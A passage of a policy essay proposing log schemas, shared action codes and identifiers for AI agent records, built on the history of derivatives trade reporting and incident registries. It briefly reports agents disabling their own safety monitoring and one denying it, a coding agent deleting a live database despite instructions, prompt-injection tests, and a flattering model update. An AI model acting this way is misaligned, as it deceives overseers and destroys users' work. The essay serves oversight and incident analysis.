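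On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, even though it had built the agents and could examine them directly. The cases also weaken the argument for leaving the only copy of a log with the operator, because an agent that can interfere with monitoring may be able to interfere with the log too.

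### What the registries can count

Several organisations collect AI incidents from public sources, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to standardise the terms used to describe them. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard".

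The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can collect comparable reports and still adapt them to their own laws. The EU's draft guidance on Article 73 aims to align with the framework, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The framework standardises how incidents are described after they happen, but not the logs behind those descriptions.

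The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers incidents and hazards from the news. The AI Incident Database, an older public collection, groups press and other public reports of the same event into one record and classifies it by attributes such as sector and type of harm. Neither normally has the agent's logs, system details or information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues cite earlier work on two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and one after the software misidentified a stop sign. A classification by harm and broad technical cause could put both accidents in the same category, even though they would need different fixes.

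*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records how agents in particular go wrong. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record needs a permanent identifier, a source that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The schema also requires an entry for the agent's role in the event, its degree of autonomy, what its tools could do, how the problem began and what happened to any safeguard. If the source does not establish one of these, the curators mark it as unknown.

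Kumar and colleagues left safeguard outcomes, the privileges of the agent's tools and the size of financial losses out of their statistics because too few public accounts covered them. An operator's log could supply much of this information.

The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, which the registry counts as real harm. It does not count EchoLeak as real harm, because no source documented a customer losing data. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm.

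This figure depends on who supplied the records, so it should not be read as a failure rate. Security researchers contributed 285 of the 487 records by disclosing flaws or staging demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the 24% rose to 40%. NASA similarly warns that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot show how often something happens.

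To calculate a failure rate, an authority would also need to know how often agents did the same task without trouble. Operators could supply this without handing over their logs, for example by reporting how many orders each version of an agent placed in a month. Ten wrong orders in a thousand would call for a different response from ten in ten million.

Even so, a collection of incidents can reveal failures that other collections have missed. Kumar and colleagues compared their incident registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of agent security in which an attacker triggers every failure. The registry has 92 failures that, like A's order, involved no attacker, and 87 of those did real harm.

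### Incident reports in EU finance

Financial firms in the EU already work under a strict version of this approach. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to report major technology incidents, such as cyberattacks or system failures. Firms judge whether an incident is major using criteria that include the number of clients affected, the incident's duration and geographical spread, data losses and economic impact. ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) describes the first year of reporting.

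A firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It then sends updates, and a final report once it has resolved the root cause. The national authority forwards the reports to the EU's financial authorities, which work out whether other countries need to know. A&O Shearman notes that for AI systems in finance, the AI Act requires another report only where an incident involves fundamental rights.

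Trade repositories are among the firms that must report incidents, and they report to ESMA, their supervisor. ESMA has used these reports without anyone having to hand over a full system log. The most common data problem was unavailability, which can point to technology that several firms share, and which ESMA links directly to late or missing regulatory reports. ESMA also uses the number of transactions affected by an incident at a repository as a sign of how many derivatives reports may have been affected.

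The data were still poor. DORA had standard templates and secure submission channels, but in 2025 it had no automatic validation of the contents. ESMA found that different types of firm interpreted the reporting requirements differently, so one firm might not have reported an incident that another classified as major. Before the authorities could prepare their first joint annual report, ESMA had to clean up formats, harmonise identifiers and country codes, merge duplicate fields, and flag the latest final version of each report.

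Reporting only incidents greatly reduces the amount of data, but the authorities still had to deal with formats, identifiers and duplicates, much as they do with derivatives reports. They had a final template, whereas for Article 73 of the AI Act the Commission had published a draft, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum found that the final guidance was still missing when the duty to report began in the summer of 2026.

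## Whether the format must be fixed before reporting begins

US derivatives reporting also began without a specified data format. At the end of 2012 the CFTC began receiving swap data under rules that listed only what firms had to report. Within months its staff found they could not use the data, and fixing the problem took about ten years.

### The US launch

In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress directed the CFTC to set data standards for both firms and repositories, according to the CFTC's *Review of Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2014). The CFTC's technology advisers were discussing standards in December 2011, but the CFTC finished its main reporting rules in January 2012, before the advisers delivered their recommendations in March. Commissioner O'Malia, who chaired the advisory committee, said in his *Opening Statement of Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia* (2013) that the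 resulting problems were no surprise.

O'Malia (2013) said in a March speech, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, that more than 70 swap dealers were each reporting in the format of their own internal systems, so even correct data arrived in more than 70 versions. The rules required over a thousand fields for each swap, and firms left many of them empty. The CFTC was getting data on only thousands of swaps a day, but none of its programs could load the files without crashing. O'Malia blamed the CFTC's technology as well as its rules, and a common format would not have fixed the technology.

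O'Malia also said that staff could not find the "London Whale" in the files. This was Bruno Iksil, a JPMorgan trader in London whose net position in credit derivatives grew from $51 billion in late 2011 to $157 billion, according to Financial Advisor. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on it in 2012. Five days before O'Malia's speech, a Senate subcommittee had reported that managers pressed traders to hide the losses by overvaluing their positions, and that the bank withheld key information from its main regulator (Treasury & Risk, 2013).

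Usable trade reports could have revealed the size of the position, whatever value the bank put on it. Staff would have had to collect every contract on the same credit index from every part of JPMorgan, then subtract the protection the bank had bought from the protection it had sold. To do this, they would have needed to know whether the bank was the buyer or the seller in each contract. Reversing the two in a single $1 billion contract makes the net figure wrong by $2 billion.

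The search for the Whale was a flawed test of the data, though, because Iksil built the position before US reporting began, so the files may never have contained all of it. In a later speech, *Dodd-Frank Regulatory Framework* (2013), O'Malia spoke of finding the Whale "or any other systemic entities", which suggests that he used the name as shorthand for any dangerously large position. He also regularly criticized the speed at which the CFTC wrote its rules. But advisers to the Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the US Treasury, reached a similar diagnosis. They found that no standard defined the meaning of the data that dealers had to report, according to the OFR's *Data and Technology Subcommittee* (2013).

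The CFTC left much open in its original field lists. In *Exhibit A-Minimum Primary Economic Terms Data-Credit Swaps and Equity Swaps*, the only explanation for "Notional amount 1" is "For currency 1". For the type of contract, the exhibit gives examples after "E.g." rather than a complete list. If a product had no approved code, a firm could use whatever code or description its repository used, so the same product could have a different name in each repository.

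A year later little had changed. In March 2014 O'Malia said the CFTC had no single database of swaps and relied on four repositories, one of which was handling the 60 million messages a week. To look something up, staff had to visit each repository's portal, request a report and scroll by hand through sometimes 200 or more columns for each swap. The CFTC's weekly summary of the market took two economists working full time.

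### Ten years of repair

The CFTC started its repair with a small set of fields. In April 2013 O'Malia asked its staff and the repositories to compare their data field by field, and in August the staff issued guidance on 30 fields for credit default swaps. They planned three more phases of about 30 fields each, then interest rate swaps and later other commodities. DTCC, a company that runs trade repositories, later recommended starting the same way globally, with a dictionary of roughly 30 credit fields that it considered critical to financial stability (DerivSource).

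The drawback of starting small was that data on the products left until last remained bad. More than four years after US reporting began, DeFrancesco's *Beware the Commodity Swap Data Swamp* reported that data on commodity swaps had become worse. A managing director at one dealer called the data "completely unusable". Some interviewees blamed the CFTC, while others blamed the variety of standards or repositories that resisted working together.

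Two international bodies, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures and the International Organization of Securities Commissions, published a fuller set of definitions in April 2018. *Harmonisation of critical OTC derivatives data elements (other than UTI and UPI)* (2018) gives each field a definition, a format and a set of permitted values. It covers 101 fields, according to ESMA's *Inclusion of CDEs* (2020). Authorities had to write the definitions into their own rules before they bound any firm.

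That took several more years. The CFTC proposed requiring the new definitions in February 2020 (FOW, 2020), and its rewritten rules took effect in December 2022. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) now publish a manual that gives a definition, format and permitted values for every field firms must report (CSA, 2024). Japan's reporting guidance refers firms to the CFTC's technical specification and to the global definitions (RegAlert).

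In the EU, EMIR REFIT has required firms since April 2024 to send their reports in a common template based on ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. The template uses XML, a text format that puts a label around every value. All firms must use the same labels in the same arrangement, so software can check, for example, that a date is in the right place and in a valid format.

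### How one date can distort a total

Even the "effective date" field needs a definition. It usually means the day a contract's obligations begin, but the protection that Iksil traded often refers to an index of companies, and the index has its own dates, including a "roll date" when a new version replaces the old one.

Suppose banks X and Y each sell $100 million of protection on the same index on 10 June, with immediate effect. X reports 10 June as the effective date, and Y reports 20 March, when the current version of the index began. An authority then adds up the protection in force at the end of each quarter.

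| Date | True total | Total from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $0 | $100 million |
| 30 June | $200 million | $200 million |
| Growth over the quarter | $200 million | $100 million |

The total for June is correct, but the reported growth is half the actual growth. A position growing as fast as the Whale's would appear to grow much more slowly than it did. Both banks entered valid dates in the correct format, so an automatic format check would accept both reports.

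The Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC), a body of financial authorities from more than 50 countries, has maintained the global definitions since 2020. In *Harmonisation of critical OTC derivatives data elements (other than UTI and UPI)* (2024), it proposed stating explicitly that the effective date of a contract on an index is not the index's roll date. It proposed similar clarifications for options, where firms might enter the date of the underlying asset, and for forward rate agreements, where they might enter the settlement date. The ROC (2025) published a revised definition of effective date in December 2025, more than seven years after the first global one.

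Notional amounts cause the same trouble. EU rules already had definitions and formats for them, but ESMA's *Notional amount and quantity* (2020) recommended adopting the global guidance's detailed instructions for each type of product. An oil swap might cover 10,000 barrels a month for a year. Unless the definition specifies whether to report the monthly or the total quantity, one firm could report 10,000 barrels and another 120,000, and both could defend their figure. A's order for machine parts has this problem if A counts parts and B counts packs.

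The meaning of each field has to be settled before the first report, but the file layout can be repaired later with some effort. A program can turn 70 date formats into one, and a language model could now probably write that program in an afternoon. Cheaper conversion software would still not have helped here, because no program can reliably determine which of two dates a firm meant if the firm did not record it.

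### The price of detail

The later history of the definitions suggests that the CFTC would have got much of the specification wrong if it had written it in full in 2012. The first global guidance appeared in 2018 after years of international work, and the ROC has replaced it three times since, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The first revision was meant to remove errors and ambiguities and align the formats with ISO 20022 (National Law Review). The latest added a field for the company that submits the report, although many countries already collected this information.

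The ROC's rule is to change definitions only when needed, but it has found fields easier to add than to remove. Industry respondents suggested dropping several that perhaps no country would ever adopt, such as a second "beneficiary" field and its accompanying indicator. The ROC is keeping them until all the relevant countries have put the guidance into effect, when it plans to review them.

Changes to reporting rules are expensive for the firms that have to follow them. ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (July 2026) named frequent and uncoordinated rule changes as one of the three biggest causes of reporting costs in the EU. Firms report trades under three main laws: EMIR for derivatives, MiFIR for trades in financial instruments more generally, and SFTR for securities lending and similar deals. Legislators review each law on its own timetable, and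 every review can require firms to redesign their data, test their systems and install new software. For large reporting firms, this work costs about as much as daily reporting.

Overlapping laws were another of the three causes. A firm may have to report the same derivative under more than one law, each with its own schema, checks and route to the authorities. ESMA also considered a temporary reform that would have changed the schemas before a larger reform changed them again. It found that this would be the most burdensome of the three temporary options and recommended going straight to the larger reform.

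ESMA's evidence only weakly supports the case against fixing a format early. Much of it comes from firms that would like to spend less on reporting, and ESMA compared the present laws with a single combined system, which does little to show whether a format should be fixed early or late. Firms objected to having several schemas for one trade, a problem that a common schema agreed at the start would have prevented. US firms also had to pay for changes when the format was left open, because they had to rebuild their first reporting systems.

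ESMA attributes reporting costs mainly to the structure of the system, not to the volume of data. If the same is true for agent logs, a longer list of fields that never changes may cost operators less than a shorter one that changes every few months. ESMA wants the new EU templates to be modular, so that a firm fills in only the parts that apply to a trade. It also wants legislators to set the principles and leave the technical details to rules that are easier to amend.

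### One small schema for three kinds of agent log

The frameworks that run agents change faster than swaps ever did. New tools appear every month, and the proposed log formats are still changing. If a regulator had fixed a detailed schema for agents in 2024, much of it would probably be out of date by now. But the frameworks may have enough in common for a much smaller schema to last.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had to find out whether the log format must be fixed in advance because they wanted to audit agents that ran on different software. Their system, HarnessAudit, checks whether agents stay within their permissions during 210 test tasks, such as processing a refund or fixing a software defect. They tested Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the independent framework OpenClaw, each of which writes its logs differently.

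They converted all three into a schema with two kinds of action. A tool call has the tool's name, the values the agent sent and the result. A communication has a sender, a recipient and the content of the message. Every action also has a run number, a time, a place in the sequence, the agent's identifier and role, and the location of the original entry. Three other kinds of entry mark the start of a run, the end of a run and decisions about access.

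To convert the Codex logs, the software matched each log file to an agent by the agent's working folder, then paired each tool call with its result. For all three frameworks, it removed prefixes from tool names and split each group message into one entry per recipient. A single program could then check every log for violations, regardless of which framework had produced it, and could repeat the check later without rerunning the agents.

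This is good evidence that a small schema can work across frameworks, but weaker evidence that it would work between companies, because Liu and colleagues ran everything themselves. They chose the run numbers and wrote the list of roughly ninety tools, including which values identified a customer, an order or a file. Their program could therefore recognise when an agent used the right tool on the wrong customer's record. Between A, P and B, the two-action schema would leave the meaning of "qty" as unspecified as the format from Birkholz and colleagues does, which would repeat the CFTC's mistake at the level of the tool's values.

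### A core record for the order

The swap definitions and HarnessAudit both suggest requiring a small core of fields in every agent record, with separate extensions for particular kinds of action. A field belongs in the core if an outsider needs it to connect or compare records and it means the same thing whether the agent is buying parts or reading a file. By this test, the record of the sub-agent's order to B has eleven core fields.

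| Core field | Definition | Value for the sub-agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Core version | Version of the definitions that this record follows | 1.0 |
| Shared reference | One code for the whole purchase, used by every party | 7731 |
| Step | Number of this action, and of the action that led to it | 3, after 2 (the handover from the purchasing agent) |
| Operator | Organisation for which the agent acts; not the platform or the model's developer | Company A |
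| Acting agent | Agent that sent the request, with its software version | A's sub-agent, version 4.2 |
| Recipient | Organisation that receives the request | Supplier B |
| Type of action | One value from a closed list, such as instruct, delegate, order or pay | Order |
| Time | When the request left the agent's system, in universal time; not when B accepted it or when P wrote the record | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 |
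| Status | Sent, accepted, refused, failed or cancelled | Accepted |
| Full log | Who holds it, and until when | Platform P, until 1 June 2027 |
| Extension | Further definitions that apply to this action | Purchase, version 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues could manage without several of these. They ran every agent, so they didn't need an operator or a shared reference, and they could find the full log on their own disk. The status field deliberately has no value for "successful", the label Sharif's format would very likely have given the order for 10,000 parts.

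None of the eleven fields shows that anything went wrong. An investigator needs the purchase extension to see that, and the extension would apply to the employee's instruction as well as to the order.

| Purchase field | Employee's instruction | Sub-agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Item code | The machine part | The machine part |
| Quantity, in single parts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Parts per pack | Blank | 10, if B sells packs |
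| Price per part, with currency | Blank | B's quoted price |
| Total price, with currency | Blank | Quantity times price per part |

The quantity field needs a definition as careful as the one for the effective date. It could read, "The number of single parts the supplier is to deliver, not the number of packs or order lines. If the supplier sells packs, the quantity is the number of packs multiplied by the number of parts in each." The value must be a whole number above zero. Goods sold by weight or volume would need a separate field.

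An investigator who searched for reference 7731 would now find 1,000 in one record and 10,000 in another. The investigator still could not tell from the records why the numbers differ, but would learn that P holds the full log and when P may delete it. An entry could still be wrong despite the definition. If the sub-agent believed that each pack was a single part, P's software might record 1,000, and only a record from B would show 10,000.

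The extension has to be compulsory for every purchase, or operators will leave it out, much as swap dealers left fields empty in 2013. It can still develop separately from the core. If payments need a new field, only the payment extension changes, and an agent that reads files is unaffected. If P replaces its agent framework, P must update its log converter, but B doesn't have to do anything. P should also record where each original entry is, as Liu and colleagues do, so that someone can trace conversion errors.

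New versions of the core and all the extensions could come out together on one fixed date a year, which would avoid the uncoordinated changes that ESMA describes. A field should never change its meaning, because anyone comparing records from before and after the change would be mixing two definitions. If "time" has to mean the moment of acceptance, that should be a new field. New kinds of action will appear between releases, so the list of actions needs a value for "other", with a short description. If many records use it, their descriptions will show which extension to write next.

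### Testing the size of the core

Nobody has tested whether eleven fields are too many or too few. Several companies could do so by staging a few hundred transactions between their agents and planting known faults in some of them, such as a confusion of units, a spending limit that changes halfway through, or a hidden instruction in a web page. One group of investigators would get only the core records, another would also get the extensions, and a third would get the full logs. A field is unnecessary if investigators find just as many faults without it.

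An easier test should come first. Engineers at ten companies could each fill in the record for the same twenty actions without talking to one another. If they enter different values for a field, its definition is not ready. If the CFTC had asked even a few dealers to do this with one swap in 2011, it would probably have discovered the problem before the first report.

Someone could decide which fields belong in the core and which in an extension by applying the definitions to every new release of the main agent frameworks for a year. Any field that needs a new definition in that time is too unstable for the core. Meanwhile, the authorities that will use the records should write down the questions they want to answer. In May 2013, months after reporting had begun, O'Malia was still urging each CFTC division to work out what it needed. Fields that don't help answer any of the authorities' questions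 can be dropped, and any that remain unused after a few years should expire unless someone makes a case for keeping them.

The staged transactions could also show that the size of the core matters less than its supporters think. If investigators with the core and extensions find nearly as many faults as those with full logs, the small record is enough for a first search. If they usually get stuck until they can read the agents' messages and reasoning, adding core fields will not help much, and it would be more useful to make sure P and M still have the full logs when someone asks for them.

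## Which identifiers are needed and who issues them

Reference 7731 can link the five organisations' records of A's purchase only if one organisation creates the number and the other four copy it. EU derivatives reporting began in 2014 with a code for this purpose, but there was no binding rule on who should create it. Two banks could therefore give the same trade different codes, and the EU took ten years to introduce a full set of rules that always assigns one party to create the code.

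### Three codes for one swap

| Code | What it identifies | How it is built | Who issues it | When it became usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI | One legal entity, such as a company or a fund | 20 letters and digits: a prefix for the issuer, a part for the entity, two check digits | Accredited organisations, 33 of them in 2019 | G20 leaders endorsed the system in 2012; a global foundation has run it since 2014 |
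| UTI | One transaction | The LEI of whoever creates the code, then up to 32 letters and digits | One party to the trade, or a platform or clearing house | Global guidance in February 2017; compulsory in this form in the EU since April 2024 |
| UPI | One type of product | 12 letters and digits | A single organisation, the Derivatives Service Bureau | Global guidance in September 2017; available since October 2023 |

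Anyone can look up an LEI for free and find the entity's name, address and often its parent companies. An entity applies for its own LEI, and the issuer checks the entity's details against a source such as a business register. According to the FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), a first registration cost $65 or less in almost every country, and a yearly renewal $50 or less.

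A UPI points to an entry in a shared library of product descriptions. The manufacturer's swap would have the same UPI as other euro swaps of a fixed rate against the same market rate, whatever their size. In the first US reports, firms had to invent a name for the product. With a UPI, they look up the code instead.

Reporting duties began before most of these codes existed. In September 2014, seven months after EU reporting began, the FSB (2014) was still calling for the worldwide introduction of the LEI and the creation of the other two. It considered all three critical to any method of combining data from different repositories.

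### How a missing UTI distorts a total

Suppose banks X and Y agree to two interest rate swaps on the same day, each for €50 million and on identical terms. Both banks report both swaps, X to one repository and Y to another. An authority that combines the two databases has four reports, and the total amount it calculates depends on how it treats them.

| Method | Swaps counted | Total notional |
|---|---|---|
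| Add up every report | 4 | €200 million |
| Treat identical reports as copies of one swap | 1 | €50 million |
| Count each UTI once | 2 | €100 million (correct) |

In a February 2014 consultation paper, the FSB warned of the first error, in which two parties report one event to repositories in different countries. The second, less obvious error comes from comparing the terms of trades to remove duplicates, which is unreliable because two real trades may have the same terms.

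When X and Y send a swap to a clearing house, the clearing house becomes the counterparty to each of them, so one contract becomes two. Each new contract needs its own UTI, and the original has to be closed or it will still be counted in the total. In 2014 some countries wanted firms to report this as a change to the old swap, and others as the end of that swap and the start of new ones.

By November 2015 the FSB had compared the repositories' totals with other market statistics and found signs of double counting. Its review concluded (Finding 12) that inconsistent trade and product codes, patchy use of the LEI and limits on access made it difficult for many authorities to add up the data accurately, even within some countries. The FSB also blamed uncertainty over who had to report a trade and requirements for firms to report some trades in more than one country.

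### "Fastest finger first"

Just before the EU deadline in February 2014, JWG's *The OTC mirage* described a market in which exchanges, trading platforms, clearing houses and trading firms could all generate UTIs. For trades with each other, some trading firms planned to follow tie-breaker rules from ISDA, the industry's trade association. Others planned to use whichever code came first, an approach known as "fastest finger first".

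In a race like this, both firms can think they were first. If X creates a code and sends it to Y, but Y created its own a second earlier and sent it to X, each can reasonably report its own code unless they compare the times and trust each other's clocks. A tie-breaker avoids the race only if both firms use the same one. JWG added that most firms were preparing to manually enter the codes they received from others.

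Four months into EU reporting, the head of a trade repository told a conference that only about 30% of OTC reports held in different repositories could be paired. For exchange-traded derivatives, which EU firms also had to report, the figure was 3%. *Just 3% of some futures reports can be matched* attributed the problem to missing trade identifiers. JWG had expected particular trouble with exchange-traded contracts, because clearing houses built their codes differently and some outside Europe did not plan to generate any.

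These figures come from one executive at an early stage, and the OTC figure leaves out pairs of reports within a single repository. But they are low enough to show that requiring the field did not ensure that both parties reported the same code. Later that year, GlobalCapital's *ESMA suggests UTI sticking plaster for trade reporting woes* reported that ESMA was asking firms whether it should prescribe who creates the UTI.

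### Who creates the UTI

The European Commission adopted a first remedy in October 2016, when it amended *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1247/2012* (2012). The amended regulation still left the two parties to agree on a code, but said who should create it if they could not. If none of its other rules applied, the seller had to create the code. That works for an option, but in an interest rate swap both parties pay, and it isn't obvious which of them is selling.

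CPMI and IOSCO, the two international bodies that wrote the global field definitions, looked for a better rule. In *Harmonisation of the Unique Transaction Identifier* (2017), they doubted that a central office could issue so many codes. They had also asked for a formula that would give both parties the same code without a rule for who creates it, but nobody supplied one that worked. For instance, a formula based on the terms of the trade would give X and Y's two identical swaps the same code, and would give the two banks different codes for the same swap if either made a typing error.

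CPMI-IOSCO therefore wrote a list of 13 steps for choosing one creator. It also put the creator's LEI at the front of the code, so that each creator only has to avoid repeating its own numbers. Under these steps, the creator tends to be the organisation that handles the trade first, and tends to be a regulated firm because authorities can enforce rules against it.

The EU's version is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1860* (2022), which has applied since 29 April 2024. For a trade between two parties that both report under EU rules, it works like this:

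1. If a clearing house is a party to the trade, it creates the code for its member. The member creates a different code for its own trade with a customer.
2. Otherwise, if the trade took place on a trading venue, the venue creates it.
3. Otherwise, if an electronic platform confirmed the trade, the platform creates it.
4. Otherwise, if only one party is a financial firm, that firm creates it. If neither is, but only one is above the size threshold for compulsory clearing, that one does.
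5. Otherwise, the parties agree who creates it.
6. If they can't agree, they read both LEIs backwards, and the party whose LEI then comes first in order creates the code.

If the manufacturer's swap is private and no platform confirmed it, the process stops at step 4 and the bank creates the UTI. A swap between banks X and Y might reach step 6. If X's LEI ends in 48 and Y's in 73, the reversed LEIs begin with 84 and 37, so Y's sorts first and Y creates the UTI. Both banks can work this out without contacting each other. Reversing the LEIs is also fairer, because LEIs begin with the issuer's prefix and sorting from the front would always favour customers of the same issuers.

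For a trade with a party outside the EU, the rules of the country with the earlier reporting deadline apply. If the deadlines are the same, the parties agree on who creates the identifier. If they can't agree, the fallbacks are, in order, a confirmation platform, a shared repository and the reversed LEIs. According to Perrott's *Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) Explained*, Australia, Singapore and the UK also introduced the CPMI-IOSCO steps in 2024.

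The creator must pass on the code by 10:00 UTC on the next working day. If the code is late, the other party should ask for it rather than report one of its own, according to ESMA guidance in Better Regulation's *UTI generation*. The creator may delegate generating the code, which then begins with the LEI of the organisation that produced it.

### "No LEI, no trade"

This system works only if firms have legal entity identifiers (LEIs), and for years few obtained them. In 2016 the issuers registered an average of 5,600 new LEIs a month. The EU's MiFID II rules for securities markets, which took effect in January 2018, barred investment firms from trading for corporate clients that had no LEI.

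The number of LEIs worldwide nearly doubled in response, from 550,000 in August 2017 to 1,097,000 in February 2018, and issuers registered more than 100,000 a month in the three months before the rules began. These figures are from a speech by ESMA's executive director, in Markets Media's *ESMA’s Verena Ross* (2018). The rule placed the duty on firms that ESMA and national authorities could regulate. A client had no legal duty to get an LEI, but its broker had to turn it away if it didn't have one.

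In December 2017 ESMA learned that some firms would not have codes for all their clients in time, so it allowed a six-month transition period before strict enforcement (ESMA, 2017). ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) confirmed that there would be no extension.

Growth in the number of LEIs slowed after the deadline. The total reached almost 1.8 million by early 2021, and DTCC's *Why the LEI is Important for Firms in Asia* attributes the moderate pace to a lack of broad legal requirements. In its 2019 review, the FSB estimated that only 2% to 7% of eligible entities in Canada, the EU and the United States had an LEI.

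The details behind a code also go out of date if nobody has to maintain them. In early 2019, only 46% of US LEIs due for renewal had been renewed. Among parties to EU derivatives reports, where anyone with a duty to report must renew, fewer than 1% of LEIs had lapsed. In 56% of cases the ultimate parent company had no LEI, which makes it hard to add up the positions of a whole corporate group.

### Seven identifiers for agent records

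Agent records need more codes than derivatives reports, because an investigator has to identify the software as well as the companies.

| Identifier | What it identifies in A's purchase | Who should issue it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | A, P, M, B and C | The existing LEI issuers |
| Operator | A, as the organisation for which the sub-agent acts | Nobody; the field holds A's LEI |
| Agent instance | The particular running copy that sent the order | The platform, P |
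| Model and version | The exact model that wrote the order | The developer, M |
| Delegation chain | Employee to purchasing agent to sub-agent, with the limits at each step | Each party that hands over the task adds a link |
| Action | The order itself, in both P's and B's records | One organisation, chosen by a rule |
| Incident | The mistaken order, if anyone reports it | The authority that receives the first report |

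The operator needs its own field because an LEI identifies an organisation but not its role. Without that field, an investigator who found the LEIs of A, P and M in one record could not tell which of them the agent was working for.

Unlike the other codes, the incident code needs to come from the authority. A and B might each report the same order without knowing about the other's report, and if each created its own incident code, one incident would have two codes. If each report lists the action codes involved, the authority can see that both reports concern the same order and give them one incident code.

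Published proposals cover parts of this list. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and making information about it available to those who deal with it. They consider IDs most warranted where a system can greatly affect the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South et al., 2025), focuses on delegation. An agent that logs in with its user's own credentials leaves a record that looks as though the user acted. The paper recommends that the agent present proof that it is acting on the user's behalf, so that the record names both.

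*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes records that go further towards joining the logs of different organisations. Each record can include the identity of the agent that requested the action, the scope of the authority it passed on, and the hash of the earlier record in that agent's own log. In tests on artificial logs, searching these structured fields for delegations returned only relevant records, whereas about one in thirteen results of a plain text search was relevant.

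Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how companies could apply existing identity standards to their agents. The IETF drafts by Sharif and by Kuehlewind and Birkholz contain identity fields. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

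### Copies, brief sub-agents and silent updates

A company keeps one LEI for years, but an agent is much harder to identify. If company A starts fifty copies of its purchasing agent, all of them have the same instructions, software and model, but only one placed the mistaken order. Each copy needs its own instance code, and all fifty need a shared configuration code. An investigator could then find the copy that acted and the other forty-nine that might make the same mistake.

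Someone may also copy an agent, along with its memory, halfway through a task. If the original had misunderstood B's pack sizes, the copy would start with the same misunderstanding. The copy's record should therefore identify the instance it came from. Similarly, when one derivatives contract replaces another, the new report can carry the old contract's UTI in a separate field.

A sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds, which is too short to register it with a central office. Like a single swap, it doesn't need to be registered, because P's software can create a globally unique instance code with almost no effort by putting P's LEI in front of a number it has never used before. The code would still be of little use unless P recorded which operator, configuration and model it belonged to.

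Model versions are harder to identify because a model can change while its name stays the same. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025 had the same name as the version before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues identify software by its hash, which works for the agent software and tools that P holds, but P can't hash M's model because it runs on M's computers.

M therefore has to issue the version code and return it with every response, and P has to store it. M should change the code whenever it changes anything that could affect the output, including the model, filters and hidden instructions. Outsiders would have trouble checking that M does this. They could send the model the same test questions every day and look for a sudden shift in the answers while the code stays the same, but a shift would only suggest an update, without proving it.

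### Codes that could follow people

Private individuals can't get an LEI, so in EU derivatives reports a firm identifies such a customer by its own LEI followed by a code it assigns to the person. Mondaq describes how this goes wrong when a firm's trading platforms use different internal IDs for the same customer. The customer then appears under several codes, and an authority adding up the customer's positions gets the wrong total.

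Codes that differ from firm to firm also protect privacy, because nobody can use them to track a customer across firms. This matters more for agents than for derivatives, because far more people will use an agent to shop than will trade swaps. If a personal shopping agent had one permanent code, shops could pool their records and work out what its owner buys, including medicines.

An agent that acts for a private person should therefore get a new instance code for each task. Only its platform would keep the record linking the code to the person, and an authority with a legal right to know could ask for it. This would prevent a shop from recognising an agent that had cheated it before, but the shop could still complain to the platform, whose LEI is in the code.

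Action codes can also reveal the identity of business users. CPMI-IOSCO noted that publishing a UTI could reveal one of the parties to a trade, because the code may begin with that party's LEI. An action code that begins with A's LEI would reveal A to anyone who saw it, including M, which otherwise knows only its customer, P. If P creates the codes, M sees only P's LEI.

### A rule for the shared action code

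Unlike most swaps, a request from one agent to another has an obvious sender, so the rule for action codes can be shorter than the 13 steps for UTIs.

1. If one platform carries the request between the two organisations, the platform creates the code.
2. Otherwise, the operator of the agent that sends the request creates the code before the request leaves.
3. If that operator has no LEI and nobody to create the code for it, the recipient creates the code and returns it with its first reply.
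4. An operator may delegate the work. The code begins with the LEI of the organisation that actually creates it.
5. Everyone else copies the code unchanged. Unless rule 3 applies, a recipient that gets no code asks for one before it acts and does not make up its own.
6. A repeated request keeps its code. A changed request gets a new code and also carries the old one.

Rule 1 does not apply to the order of 10,000 parts because B does not use P. A is responsible under rule 2 and has delegated the work to P under rule 4. P's software creates a code that begins with P's LEI and sends it with the order. B files the order under its own order number as usual and stores P's code next to it.

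Each action in the purchase gets its own code in this way and also carries the reference for the whole purchase. The full form of reference 7731 would be P's LEI followed by a number P has never used before.

| Step | Action | Who creates the code | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee instructs the purchasing agent | P, for A | A and P |
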